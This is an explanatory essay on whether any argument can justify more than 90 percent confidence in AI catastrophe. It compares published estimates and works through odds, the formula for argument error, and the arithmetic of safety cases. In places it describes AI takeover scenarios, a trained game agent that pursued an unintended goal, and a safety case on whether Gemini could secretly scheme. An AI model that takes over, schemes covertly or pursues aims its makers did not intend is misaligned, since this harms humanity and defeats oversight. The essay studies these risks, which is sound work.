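# Can Any Argument Justify Near-Certainty of AI Catastrophe?

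## The claim that AI catastrophe is nearly certain, and the charge against it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will wipe out humanity or permanently end human control of the future. The leading AI companies say they want to build machines that can do anything a human mind can do, and many researchers, including some at those companies, think that success could end in disaster. People who take the danger seriously have published estimates of its probability ranging from under 3 percent to 99.99 percent. The sharpest disagreement is over whether any argument about an unprecedented event can justify near-certainty, meaning a probability above 90 percent. *Pessimists* hold that catastrophe is nearly certain on the present course, while *moderates* think it is a serious possibility but reject near-certainty.

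### The terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. No such system exists yet.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. This is difficult because engineers do not write a modern AI's aims into it directly. They run an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the system to score better in training, and they keep whatever system results. *IABIED Book Review* (2026) recounts a 2022 case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing AI for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely picked the coin up. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned identical scores during training, so the scores did not favour the aim the researchers intended.

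*AI catastrophe* means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. These are different events, since AI systems could take over and leave people alive. People in the field often use "p(doom)", the probability of doom, to cover both. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Readers therefore learn little from a percentage unless they know which event it covers and over how many years.

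### What a probability means for something that happens at most once

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's "90 percent chance of rain" by counting how often it rained on the hundreds of days given that forecast. Humanity can go extinct only once, so there is no such record for AI catastrophe, and a probability for it has to express a degree of belief. Someone who says 90 percent would in principle consider it fair to risk nine dollars to win one by betting on it. *Calibration* is the match between a person's stated probabilities and how often such statements come true, and it can be measured for that person only on other questions.

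Some critics would prefer that nobody put a number on the risk of AI catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that nobody has observed such an event and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a guess. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives his own estimate of 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

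This complaint applies to an estimate of 1 percent as much as to one of 99 percent, so it favors neither side. A number does at least commit the speaker to a definite claim, and odds show this most clearly. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Ninety percent is 9 to 1, 95 percent is 19 to 1, and 99 percent is 99 to 1, so moving from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the odds by eleven.

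The multiplication matters because evidence acts on odds. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, says:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

A person who starts at even odds needs evidence nine times more likely in a doomed world than in a safe one to become 90 percent confident of catastrophe. Moving from 90 to 99 percent requires further evidence that is eleven times more likely in the doomed world, so the last nine percentage points require stronger evidence than the forty before them. People may describe both levels of confidence as "almost surely", but humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is one in ten at 90 percent and one in a hundred at 99.

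### Who says what

The best-known pessimists work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 under another name. He at first meant to build a superintelligence there, but came to think he should prevent one instead (Collier 2025, *More Was Possible*). Nate Soares is MIRI's president.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put ruin from artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities, at ">90% likely in our lifetimes". The figure covers only misaligned AI, not people misusing AI. Soares was partly correcting listeners who kept assuming that the argument was about a small chance of enormous harm, when Soares meant a large chance. Soares argued that ruin is likely because a great many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares divided the remaining probability, under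 10 percent, among three possibilities: that humanity turns out to be far more competent about AI than it looks, that the whole model is badly wrong, and (a "teeny chance") that all the necessary things do go right.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and present understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". That sentence has a condition in it and no percentage. *IABIED Book Review* breaks the case behind it into four claims:

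- General intelligence is powerful enough to remake or destroy the world.
- Humanity will probably build a superintelligence this century.
- Aligning one is extremely difficult, so the first will probably have strange aims of its own.
- A superintelligence with such aims would cause human extinction, since people are of no use to most strange aims.

The authors compare their forecast to the prediction that an ice cube will melt: nobody can calculate the path, but almost every path leads to the same place. Quirk quotes the passage in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* and guesses that their real confidence is high but somewhat short of the natural-law certainty the comparison suggests. MIRI's own position, in *The Problem* (2024), is that smarter-than-human AI developed this decade would result in "an unprecedented catastrophe".

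Soares gave his newest figure in an October 2026 interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) covered the interview, and *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. This is not a retreat from his 2022 figure, which covered a lifetime rather than ten years, so he can consistently hold both. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gives a more extreme figure of 99.99 percent, or odds of 9,999 to 1.

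Most published estimates from worried people are much lower. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, and Elon Musk puts it at about 20 percent. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who began reading seriously on the subject in 2026, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles, though he is too uncertain to defend any particular figure.

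Four moderates have engaged most directly with the pessimists' case or with the numbers behind it.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gives 1 to 40 percent as an illustration. He puts his own estimate of existential risk from AI between 1 and 10 percent, depending on exactly what one means by it. His more recent work explains some of his disagreement with Soares. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in February 2026, he discusses AI systems strong enough to have a chance at a takeover but not sure of winning, and proposes training them to be risk-averse. An AI that values resources in strict proportion to their amount, and has an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, would want $500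 trillion to give up the attempt. A risk-averse AI might accept a modest guaranteed payment instead. If measures like this have a fair chance of working, a misaligned AI would not necessarily lead to catastrophe.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research and once worked with both of the book's authors, recommends it to lay readers but rejects its thesis. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris (2025) says he would have supported a weaker claim that begins "It is pretty unclear whether we will survive or not." In 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent, and mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying these gives roughly a 9 percent chance of extinction from such a takeover.

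Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, published estimates in 2023 that vary widely with the question. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent, with 15 points from systems that humans build and 7 from the still smarter systems that those AIs go on to build. He gave 11 percent for most humans dying because of a takeover, and 46 percent for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since his answer might be 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next. He also had little sympathy for confidence either that the problem is real and hard or that it is easy.

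The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. This estimate is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed: a 90 percent chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training fails to align them, 30 percent that better methods also fail, 40 percent that no alarming near-miss leads people to shut the project down, and 80 percent that the AI can then win. The blogger adds about 8 percent for other kinds of AI catastrophe, which brings the total to around 10 percent on the broader definition used here.

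| Who | Event | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | "Doom" | 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 for |
| Soares, 2022 | Ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes | above 90% | more than 9 to 1 for |
| Soares, 2026 | Humanity does not have ten years left | above 50% | better than even |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | about 35% | about 2 to 1 against |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% | about 3.5 to 1 against |
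| MacAskill | Existential risk from AI | 1–10% | 99 to 1 against, down to 9 to 1 against |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 2.6% | about 37 to 1 against |

The rows cover different events, so they are not exactly comparable, but the gaps between them are large. To move from Christiano's 22 percent to 90 percent, a person would need evidence that is about 32 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Someone starting from 2.6 percent would need evidence that is about 340 times more likely.

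### The moderates' charge

Few moderates think the situation is acceptable. Bentham's Bulldog, a self-described optimist compared with others who have looked into the topic, believes that a reader is more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident. Moderates object to the pessimists' confidence, saying that an estimate above 90 percent gives too little weight to factors nobody has thought of, possible errors in the pessimists' own framework, and the poor track record of people who make extreme predictions.

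The forecaster Nuño Sempere stated much of this early, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), which set out to explain his unease about estimates such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070. Sempere expects most surprises to delay advanced AI, as a pandemic or a nuclear war would by breaking supply chains. Some could speed it up, but he argues that the higher a probability already is, the more unknown factors should pull it back towards 50 percent.

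Most of the essay is about errors in the framework, particularly long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts. Each step in such a chain can seem to follow even when a concept doesn't quite fit the world. Sempere's example is an old proposal in economics to tax the value of land. The argument is that the supply of land is fixed, so the tax cannot distort anyone's decisions. This reasoning looks sound and has persuaded many people, but somebody has to measure the land's value, and the measuring can reintroduce inefficiency.

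Sempere suspects the same of the case for AI doom. Theorists developed its central ideas, such as alien values, a drive for total domination, and an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to strike, while imagining machines quite unlike today's trained neural networks. He thinks some of the worries still apply, but that it is unclear which. He adds that a small, clever group has spent years building arguments for the danger, while nobody has put comparable effort into the other side because people who find the idea absurd work on something else. A newcomer who weighs the available arguments will therefore find them skewed toward the danger.

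Sempere distinguishes the *probability within the argument*, which is how likely the outcome is if the argument for it is sound, from the *overall probability*, which also allows for the chance that the argument is wrong. He had a "weak impression" that some of the most alarmed people never move from the first to the second. His own overall probability was about 10 percent. He lists several of the essay's limits himself, including that it answers a worldview he absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held in that form. His doubts about whether advanced AI would arrive soon have also held up less well than his doubts about the reasoning.

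Reviewers of the 2025 book made the same point. Collier observes that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to craft AI by hand and concluded that it would end up with alien values, and that the book reaches the same conclusion from the fact that companies now grow AI through training. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the dynamics of superintelligence do not depend on the architecture. To Collier, they seem to accept only the evidence that supports their thesis. Lawfare's reviewer finds that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

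Bentham's Bulldog notes that many people have predicted human extinction and all of them have been wrong, which suggests that plausible extinction stories are easy to produce and hard to refute. Sempere recalls meeting someone at a social event who had done badly on a calibration test and who gave AI doom by 2070 a probability of 96 percent.

Pessimists have two main replies. The first is that survival needs many things to go right, while any one of many failures is enough for ruin, so success is improbable. The second is that when failure is the default, being wrong about the details does not make success more likely. *IABIED Book Review* compares this to holding a lottery ticket: the holder has no idea which number will win but can still be nearly sure of losing.

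## How the chance of being wrong limits the final number

A short formula connects the probability of catastrophe within an argument to the overall probability. It shows how confident a person can remain after admitting that the argument may be wrong. It also shows how likely catastrophe must still be, if the argument is wrong, to justify that confidence.

### The formula

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) proposed the formula for the opposite kind of claim, made in scientific reports that put the chance of a global disaster at, say, one in a billion. They argued that the experts behind such a report have found only the chance of disaster assuming their own argument is sound, which it may not be, since experts make mistakes.

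Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, meaning that its theory, assumptions and arithmetic are good enough for its probability to be right. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so X can happen in either case. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. With a vertical bar for "given", this becomes:

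P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability within the argument. P(X | not A) is the *probability if the argument fails*, meaning how likely the catastrophe still is if the argument for it is unsound. The overall probability, P(X), is a weighted average of the two, so it always lies between them.

Suppose that a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, and that a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance the report's argument is seriously flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of the disaster at one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, it would be much more likely that the argument was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

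Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a mistake could run either way, so the true risk could be even lower than the reported figure. But a figure of one in a billion has almost no room below it, so nearly any correction raises it. They add that "the situation is symmetric" for extremely high estimates, which doubt about the argument lowers. They give this only one sentence because they were writing about unlikely disasters, but it is the moderates' whole objection to near-certainty. If an argument puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99 percent, a correction could raise that figure by at most one percentage point but lower it by as many as ninety-nine. Any doubt about the argument lowers the total unless catastrophe is at least 99 percent likely even if the argument fails.

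Allowing for error makes both very low and very high estimates less extreme, but the size of the correction can differ greatly. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error multiplied the tiny risk by a thousand, but it lowers 99 percent only to 98.9 percent at worst. Doubts that small matter only for a figure like Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. Even if catastrophe is certain when the argument is right, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is wrong means that an overall figure of 99.99 percent requires at least a 90 percent chance of catastrophe when it is wrong. To challenge a figure of 90 percent, a moderate needs a much bigger doubt, around one in ten.

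Ord and colleagues also noticed that their reasoning applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are mistaken and that people should take reported probabilities at face value. A one-in-a-billion estimate still rises a hundredfold, because the 10 percent chance that they are right adds far more than the original estimate. This defense is weaker for estimates near 100 percent. If the correction would cut 99 percent to 85 percent, a pessimist who sees a 90 percent chance that the correction is a mistake would lower the estimate only to about 97.6 percent.

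### What is left when an argument fails

The blogger Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, explained the same idea with an election. Suppose the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight builds a model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and a reader knows nothing else about the race. Alexander would be much less confident that the incumbent will win. The model might have no relation to reality, its code might contain a ruinous bug, or the website's staff might have attached the numbers to the wrong candidates, and each of these errors happens more than once in a billion times. Alexander distinguishes the model's *internal* confidence from the *external* confidence a person should have after considering how far to trust the model.

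Without the model or any other information, a reader should give each candidate in a two-way race a 50 percent chance. Someone who thinks that one such model in a hundred is worthless should therefore be about 99.5 percent sure that the incumbent will win. Alexander admits in a footnote that 50 percent is not quite right, because incumbents in Congress win about 90 percent of the time. Using 90 percent instead, the same reader should be 99.9 percent sure. The chance of an upset falls from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, even though the reader doubts the model just as much.

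Sometimes doubt leaves an extreme probability unchanged. If Bob is one of a billion players in a lottery, he has one chance in a billion of winning. Suspecting the organizers of cheating does not change that figure, because there is no reason to think they are cheating in Bob's favor. Alexander therefore says the point is "not a fully general argument" against very high confidence.

Moderates tend to treat AI catastrophe like the election, as a yes-or-no question on which a failed argument leaves a person with a probability somewhere in the middle. Pessimists, who use a lottery comparison of their own, treat survival like Bob's ticket. The formula shows how much the pessimists' near-certainty depends on their comparison, but not which comparison is better.

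### What a figure above 90 percent requires

It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of survival, meaning here that humanity avoids both extinction and a permanent loss of control:

P(survival) = P(A) × (1 − P(X | A)) + P(not A) × (1 − P(X | not A))

Near-certainty is justified only if humanity's total chance of survival is at most 0.1. That total includes both the chance that humanity survives even though the argument is sound and the chance that it survives because the argument is unsound.

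A pessimist might be 80 percent sure that an argument is sound, and the argument, if sound, might give a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is sound and we survive is then 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. For catastrophe to be at least 90 percent likely overall, the total chance of survival can be at most 0.1, which leaves 0.092 for the case where the argument is unsound. That case has a probability of 0.2, so the chance of survival within it can be at most 0.092 ÷ 0.2, or 0.46. The pessimist therefore has to hold that catastrophe is at least 54 percent likely even if the argument is unsound. This minimum rises to 79 percent for an overall figure of 95 percent, and to 99 percent for an overall figure of 99 percent.

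At the 54 percent threshold, 9.2 of the 10 percentage points of survival probability come from worlds in which the argument is unsound. So if humanity survives, the pessimists' argument was most likely flawed. It is much less likely that the argument was sound and humanity got lucky. Ord and colleagues found a parallel result for tiny risks.

The requirement changes quickly with trust in the argument. The table keeps the probability within the argument at 99 percent.

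| Chance that the argument is sound | Needed if it fails, for 90% overall | Needed if it fails, for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 91% |
| 70% | 69% | 86% |
| 80% | 54% | 79% |
| 90% | 9% | 59% |
| 95% | nothing | 19% |

If a sound argument makes catastrophe 99 percent likely, a person who is at least about 91 percent sure the argument is sound (0.9 ÷ 0.99) reaches an overall estimate of at least 90 percent, however unlikely catastrophe is if the argument fails. Reaching 95 percent overall in the same way requires being about 96 percent sure. These thresholds are higher for a less conclusive argument. If a sound argument makes catastrophe only 95 percent likely, reaching 90 percent overall requires being about 94.7 percent sure of it, unless catastrophe could also happen if the argument fails. A person who is 80 percent sure would need catastrophe to be 70 percent likely in that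 case.

A pessimist can therefore defend near-certainty either by being more than 90 percent confident in the argument or by holding that catastrophe is likely even if the argument is wrong. Soares did both in 2022, since his estimate of a less than 10 percent chance of survival included the chance that his model was badly wrong.

The chance of being wrong also limits very low estimates. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reaches 2.6 percent through an argument that could itself be wrong. If the argument has a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and misaligned AI is 50 percent likely to kill or disempower everyone in that case, the figure rises to about 7.3 percent. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, made this complaint in a reply to the blogger in early 2026, writing that the story in which humans stay in power can also fail in many ways, and that nobody should assume they have listed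 them all.

### How often arguments turn out to be flawed

Everything now depends on whether the argument for catastrophe has a chance of error well below 9 percent or well above it. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing the question into three parts. An argument needs an adequate *theory*, meaning the general background ideas. It needs an adequate *model*, which applies those ideas to the case at hand, and it needs correct *calculations*. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose: Newton's mechanics is false in detail but will do for many asteroid problems. Since arithmetic can be right or wrong whatever it is applied to, they write:

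P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

History has examples of all three kinds of failure. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory left out radioactive decay, which supplies extra heat and was then unknown. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out reactions in one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A calculation error destroyed a NASA spacecraft at Mars in 1999, when a contractor's software used imperial units and NASA's expected metric ones.

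Alexander describes a creationist who computed the odds against a living cell assembling by pure chance as 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one, and took these as the odds that God created life. The arithmetic may have been perfect, but no biologist thinks that a cell assembled all at once by chance. The calculation used the wrong model, so it couldn't support the conclusion, however large the odds.

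Ord and colleagues collected what statistics they could find on how often such errors occur.

- **Retractions.** Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. The researchers who counted them estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Journals leave many flawed papers standing, so this is a lower bound on serious error.
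- **Drug doses.** Hospital studies found mistakes in a median of about 5 percent of drug administrations, and wrong doses in 1 to 2 percent. Staff doing simple sums with a life at stake still slip this often.
- **Published statistics.** In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.
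- **Spreadsheets.** Audits of spreadsheets in real use found error rates of around 88 percent.

Small error rates also add up over a long argument. Ord and colleagues take a physics paper with about 30 steps and suppose a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each, which gives about a 0.3 percent chance of error somewhere in the paper. By the same calculation, a 30-step argument has at least a 91 percent chance of being sound only if each step has at most about a 0.3 percent chance of error.

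We can infer little from these figures about an informal argument such as the one for AI catastrophe. They fall on both sides of the 9 percent line, depending on what counts as an error. Retractions, which usually mean that the main finding no longer holds, are rare. Rounding mistakes are common, but many don't change the conclusion. All the rates also come from calculations and papers that other people could check against records or data. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, points out that estimates of AI doom rest on theoretical argument and expert judgment, and that there is no standard method for producing them.

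The case for AI catastrophe contains little arithmetic, so it is more likely to be wrong in its theory or model than in its calculations. Ord and colleagues give examples of theories and models failing, but no rates. Two objections concern the theory. Sempere worries that the central concepts may not fit today's neural networks, and *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a response to the 2025 book, argues that MIRI's framework may not give a useful picture of progress or of the insights still missing. The post compares MIRI's position to an old estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked some veteran AI researchers how far their field had come in 20 years. They said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level AI, so Hanson concluded that at least another century remained. The veterans knew their subject well, but they were judging progress by the approaches they knew, and the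 field has since moved much faster than they estimated.

An error rate of one in a thousand would be hard to defend for an argument of this kind, since even published, refereed papers may not achieve it. A rate above 9 percent is plausible for an informal argument about something unprecedented, but these statistics cannot prove it. A pessimist who has spent 20 years looking for flaws in the argument may reasonably set the rate lower than a newcomer would.

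### Several arguments for one conclusion

A second argument can support the conclusion even if the first is unsound. If two arguments for catastrophe each have a 20 percent chance of being unsound, and their faults are independent, there is only a 4 percent chance that both are unsound. A third such argument lowers the chance that all are unsound to 0.8 percent. If any one sound argument is enough to establish a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, having two already puts the pessimist's estimate above the 91 percent threshold.

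*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), a paper on engineering arguments, distinguishes "alternative" from "complementary" support. Test results and a mathematical proof are alternative support when each can support the claim that a system is fit for use, so some confidence remains if the tests turn out to be worthless. In complementary support, each piece of evidence covers only one part of the claim, so losing any piece undermines the whole claim.

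Even adding alternative arguments does little to reduce the chance that they all fail if they share a premise. Suppose again that each argument has a 20 percent chance of being unsound, but that 15 percentage points of this come from the chance that the shared premise is false. Two arguments then both fail 15.3 percent of the time, and a hundred all fail 15 percent of the time. However many arguments the pessimist adds, reaching 90 percent still requires catastrophe to be at least 39 percent likely if they all fail.

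Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, holds that the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book survives even if more than 95 percent of its specific arguments are wrong, because humanity has to solve many hard and independent problems at once. This relies heavily on independence, but the book's arguments can share assumptions even if the problems are independent. Most of the arguments assume that a superintelligence would pursue its own aims competently and that humans could not stop it, and if either assumption is false, many of them fail together. Full independence would not be enough by itself to justify near-certainty either. If each of 20 independent arguments has a 5 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is only 64 percent.

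### The standard for safety arguments

The same arithmetic applies to arguments that an AI system is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. That part supports the claim that a company would detect a new type of attack and take its AI offline within seven days. The claim holds only if monitoring catches the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five, and the company shuts the system off within one more.

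The argument has seven components, counting the evidence and the reasoning that links it to the claim, and all of them have to hold. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95 percent confidence in the whole argument requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult to reach for any of them. When they tried lower figures, including 60, 80 and 90 percent for three pieces of evidence, confidence in the whole argument fell to 20 percent.

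Real safety cases are much larger. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted an average of 370 elements in six published examples, including about 110 pieces of evidence. If a conclusion needed all 110 and they were independent, 95 percent confidence in the conclusion would require more than 99.95 percent confidence in each piece. Barrett and colleagues warn that such calculations can be too harsh. Components are often true or false together, and an author who spells out more steps gets a lower score than one who skips them.

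When the purpose is to state a probability, someone who claims 95 percent confidence in catastrophe needs support as good as someone who claims 95 percent confidence in safety. Pessimists can reply that their argument can reach its conclusion by many alternative routes, while a safety case needs all of its many parts to hold, but they have to show that the routes are separate.

A company that wants to release a dangerous system needs strong evidence that it is safe, while a government can have good reason to stop the release even if the chance of disaster is modest. Kendiukhov also argues that extraordinary precautions do not require a 99 percent probability of doom when the stakes are this high. However, a weak safety case does not show that disaster is likely. If a company has 20 percent confidence in its safety argument, the argument gives little assurance, but it does not follow that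 disaster is 80 percent likely.

Safety engineers also use reviewers whose explicit job is to find flaws, a practice the debate over catastrophe mostly lacks. Barrett and colleagues recommend it so that the reviewers' bias offsets that of the people making the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a real example, in which six outsiders spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. One premise was that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found little support for this premise except an analogy. They also found counterexamples, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows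 computers in July 2024 without any stealth.

Critics overturned within a few months a premise that had seemed reasonable to experts at a leading company. This is only one case, and it is not direct evidence about the pessimists' premises, but Sempere complained that nobody had put comparable effort into attacking those.

### Two ways of reporting a probability

Some of the disagreement may come from people reporting different quantities. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023) describes two norms for reporting probabilities. Under *inside-view norms*, people report what their model of the world implies, without adjusting for flaws they cannot identify. Under *Knightian norms*, they adjust for such flaws first, so someone who cannot imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put the chance of cooperation at 10 or 30 percent, because the subject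 is so poorly understood.

The name comes from the economist Frank Knight. *Knightian Uncertainty*, a paper from Harvard Law School, defends a stricter sense of the term, in which people facing such uncertainty cannot assign probabilities at all. Ngo does assign them, and judges their size from the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how long the person who holds it has studied the subject and how many successful predictions they have made.

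Ngo imagines a conversation in which one person says there is a 90 percent risk from AI and the other replies that nobody can predict the future that well. They then argue about forecasting and never discuss the reasons for the 90 percent. Ngo says this kept happening in debates with Yudkowsky. The first person would do better to say "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", which the two can discuss without first agreeing on how much to allow for unknown flaws. In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Sean Herrington and colleagues (2026) present an online tool they built for working out one's own probability of doom, which lets users label their numbers as inside view or outside view.

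Ngo prefers to split a probability estimate into three parts: the chance that a claim is true, the chance that it is false, and a share for unknown flaws in the argument. The pessimist who has 80 percent trust in an argument for a 99 percent chance of catastrophe would report 79.2 percent for catastrophe, 0.8 percent for survival and 20 percent unknown. Ngo admits that people usually count the unknown part against whichever side they think has the burden of proof. The chance of catastrophe is 79.2 percent if they count it against catastrophe and 99.2 percent if they count it against survival, so two people who agree about everything in the argument can still differ by 20 points.

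Adjusting for the chance of being wrong resolves only part of the dispute. It would lower the estimate of a pessimist who hasn't yet adjusted, for example from 99 percent to 85 percent, but not that of Soares, whose 2022 figure already included the adjustment. In an older essay, which Ngo quoted in the discussion under the post, Soares agreed that people should often expect surprises and widen their error bars, and added, "But I already know how to do these things."

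Other readers of the post argued over how much to allow for being wrong. One said that AI's unpredictability made them more pessimistic, because engineers will struggle to align a system whose basic properties they cannot foresee. Another replied that doubt about a model is reassuring only if the beliefs one falls back on are reassuring. A third wanted anyone who appeals to unknown flaws to explain why they give those flaws so much weight on this subject while giving confident numbers on others.

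Harms, writing from the pessimists' side, says that the 2025 book argues for its thesis but does not argue that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of it. The authors' confidence comes from years of searching for solutions and finding none. Harms thinks that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has probably made a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should leave anyone extremely confident. This is a reasonable defense of the book, but it also means that accepting its argument does not justify readers in being as confident as its authors.

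The lower estimates are too far from the higher ones for reporting customs to explain the difference. Christiano puts the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. Suppose he accepted that a sound version of the pessimists' argument would make a takeover 99 percent likely. He could then give the argument at most about a 22 percent chance of being sound, and less if a takeover could also happen when the argument fails. So either he thinks the argument is probably wrong, or he thinks that its premises, if true, make a takeover much less likely than pessimists believe.

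## Whether failure is likely even if the pessimists' theory is wrong

Someone who is 80 percent sure of an argument that makes catastrophe 99 percent likely can be 90 percent sure of catastrophe overall only if it would still be at least 54 percent likely if the argument were wrong. That seems far too high to many moderates, since learning that an argument for disaster is wrong sounds like good news. Pessimists answer that humanity is attempting something very hard for the first time, and that people who misunderstand a hard task usually fail at it.

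### Default success and default failure

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, the AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco (2023) based this answer on a distinction between two kinds of situation. In a *default-success* situation, accidents are rare and usually happen only when several things go wrong together. Aviation has reached this point after decades of engineering, so a crash may take bad weather, a breakdown in communication and a pilot who skips part of a checklist. In a *default-failure* situation, the attempt fails unless people get many things right. A new computer program usually crashes the first time it runs, and fixing one bug doesn't help much when another can still crash it. Default failure is normal when people try something for the first time and when a competent adversary is trying to break what they have built, and building artificial general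 intelligence (AGI) involves both.

Langosco was responding to the kind of exchange Ngo describes, in which one person gives a high probability of doom and the other answers that nobody can predict the future that well. Langosco had heard it between people whose estimates were 10 percent and 0.5 percent, and between people whose estimates were 90 percent and 10 percent. The two may agree completely about how hard the future is to predict, but they disagree about whether AI is more like modern aviation or untested software. If AI is like untested software, not knowing what will happen is a reason for pessimism.

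Suppose a company's head of security believes its computer systems are almost certainly insecure, and a colleague points out that the head of security doesn't fully understand them and could be mistaken. This shouldn't reassure anyone, because a company whose own security staff don't understand its systems is probably easier to break into.

Langosco's other main example is the people who said in February 2020 that Covid had about a 90 percent chance of becoming a disaster. The disease was new and they got many details wrong, but they were right overall because the details hardly mattered. The example shows that high confidence about something new can be reasonable, but it is weak evidence about how often such warnings come true, since Langosco picked it after the event. The forecasters were also watching a disease that was already spreading and killing people, while nobody has yet observed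 a superintelligence.

Uncertainty doesn't always make the outlook worse. Langosco is unsure what the first AI to surpass human scientists will be like, and finds this discouraging because a safety plan that assumes one particular kind of AI will probably fail. But Langosco is also unsure whether governments will agree on a ban that delays advanced AI by more than ten years, which is better than being certain they will do nothing. Langosco concludes that people should specify which parts of their model of the future they doubt, instead of moving every estimate towards 50 percent out of general uncertainty.

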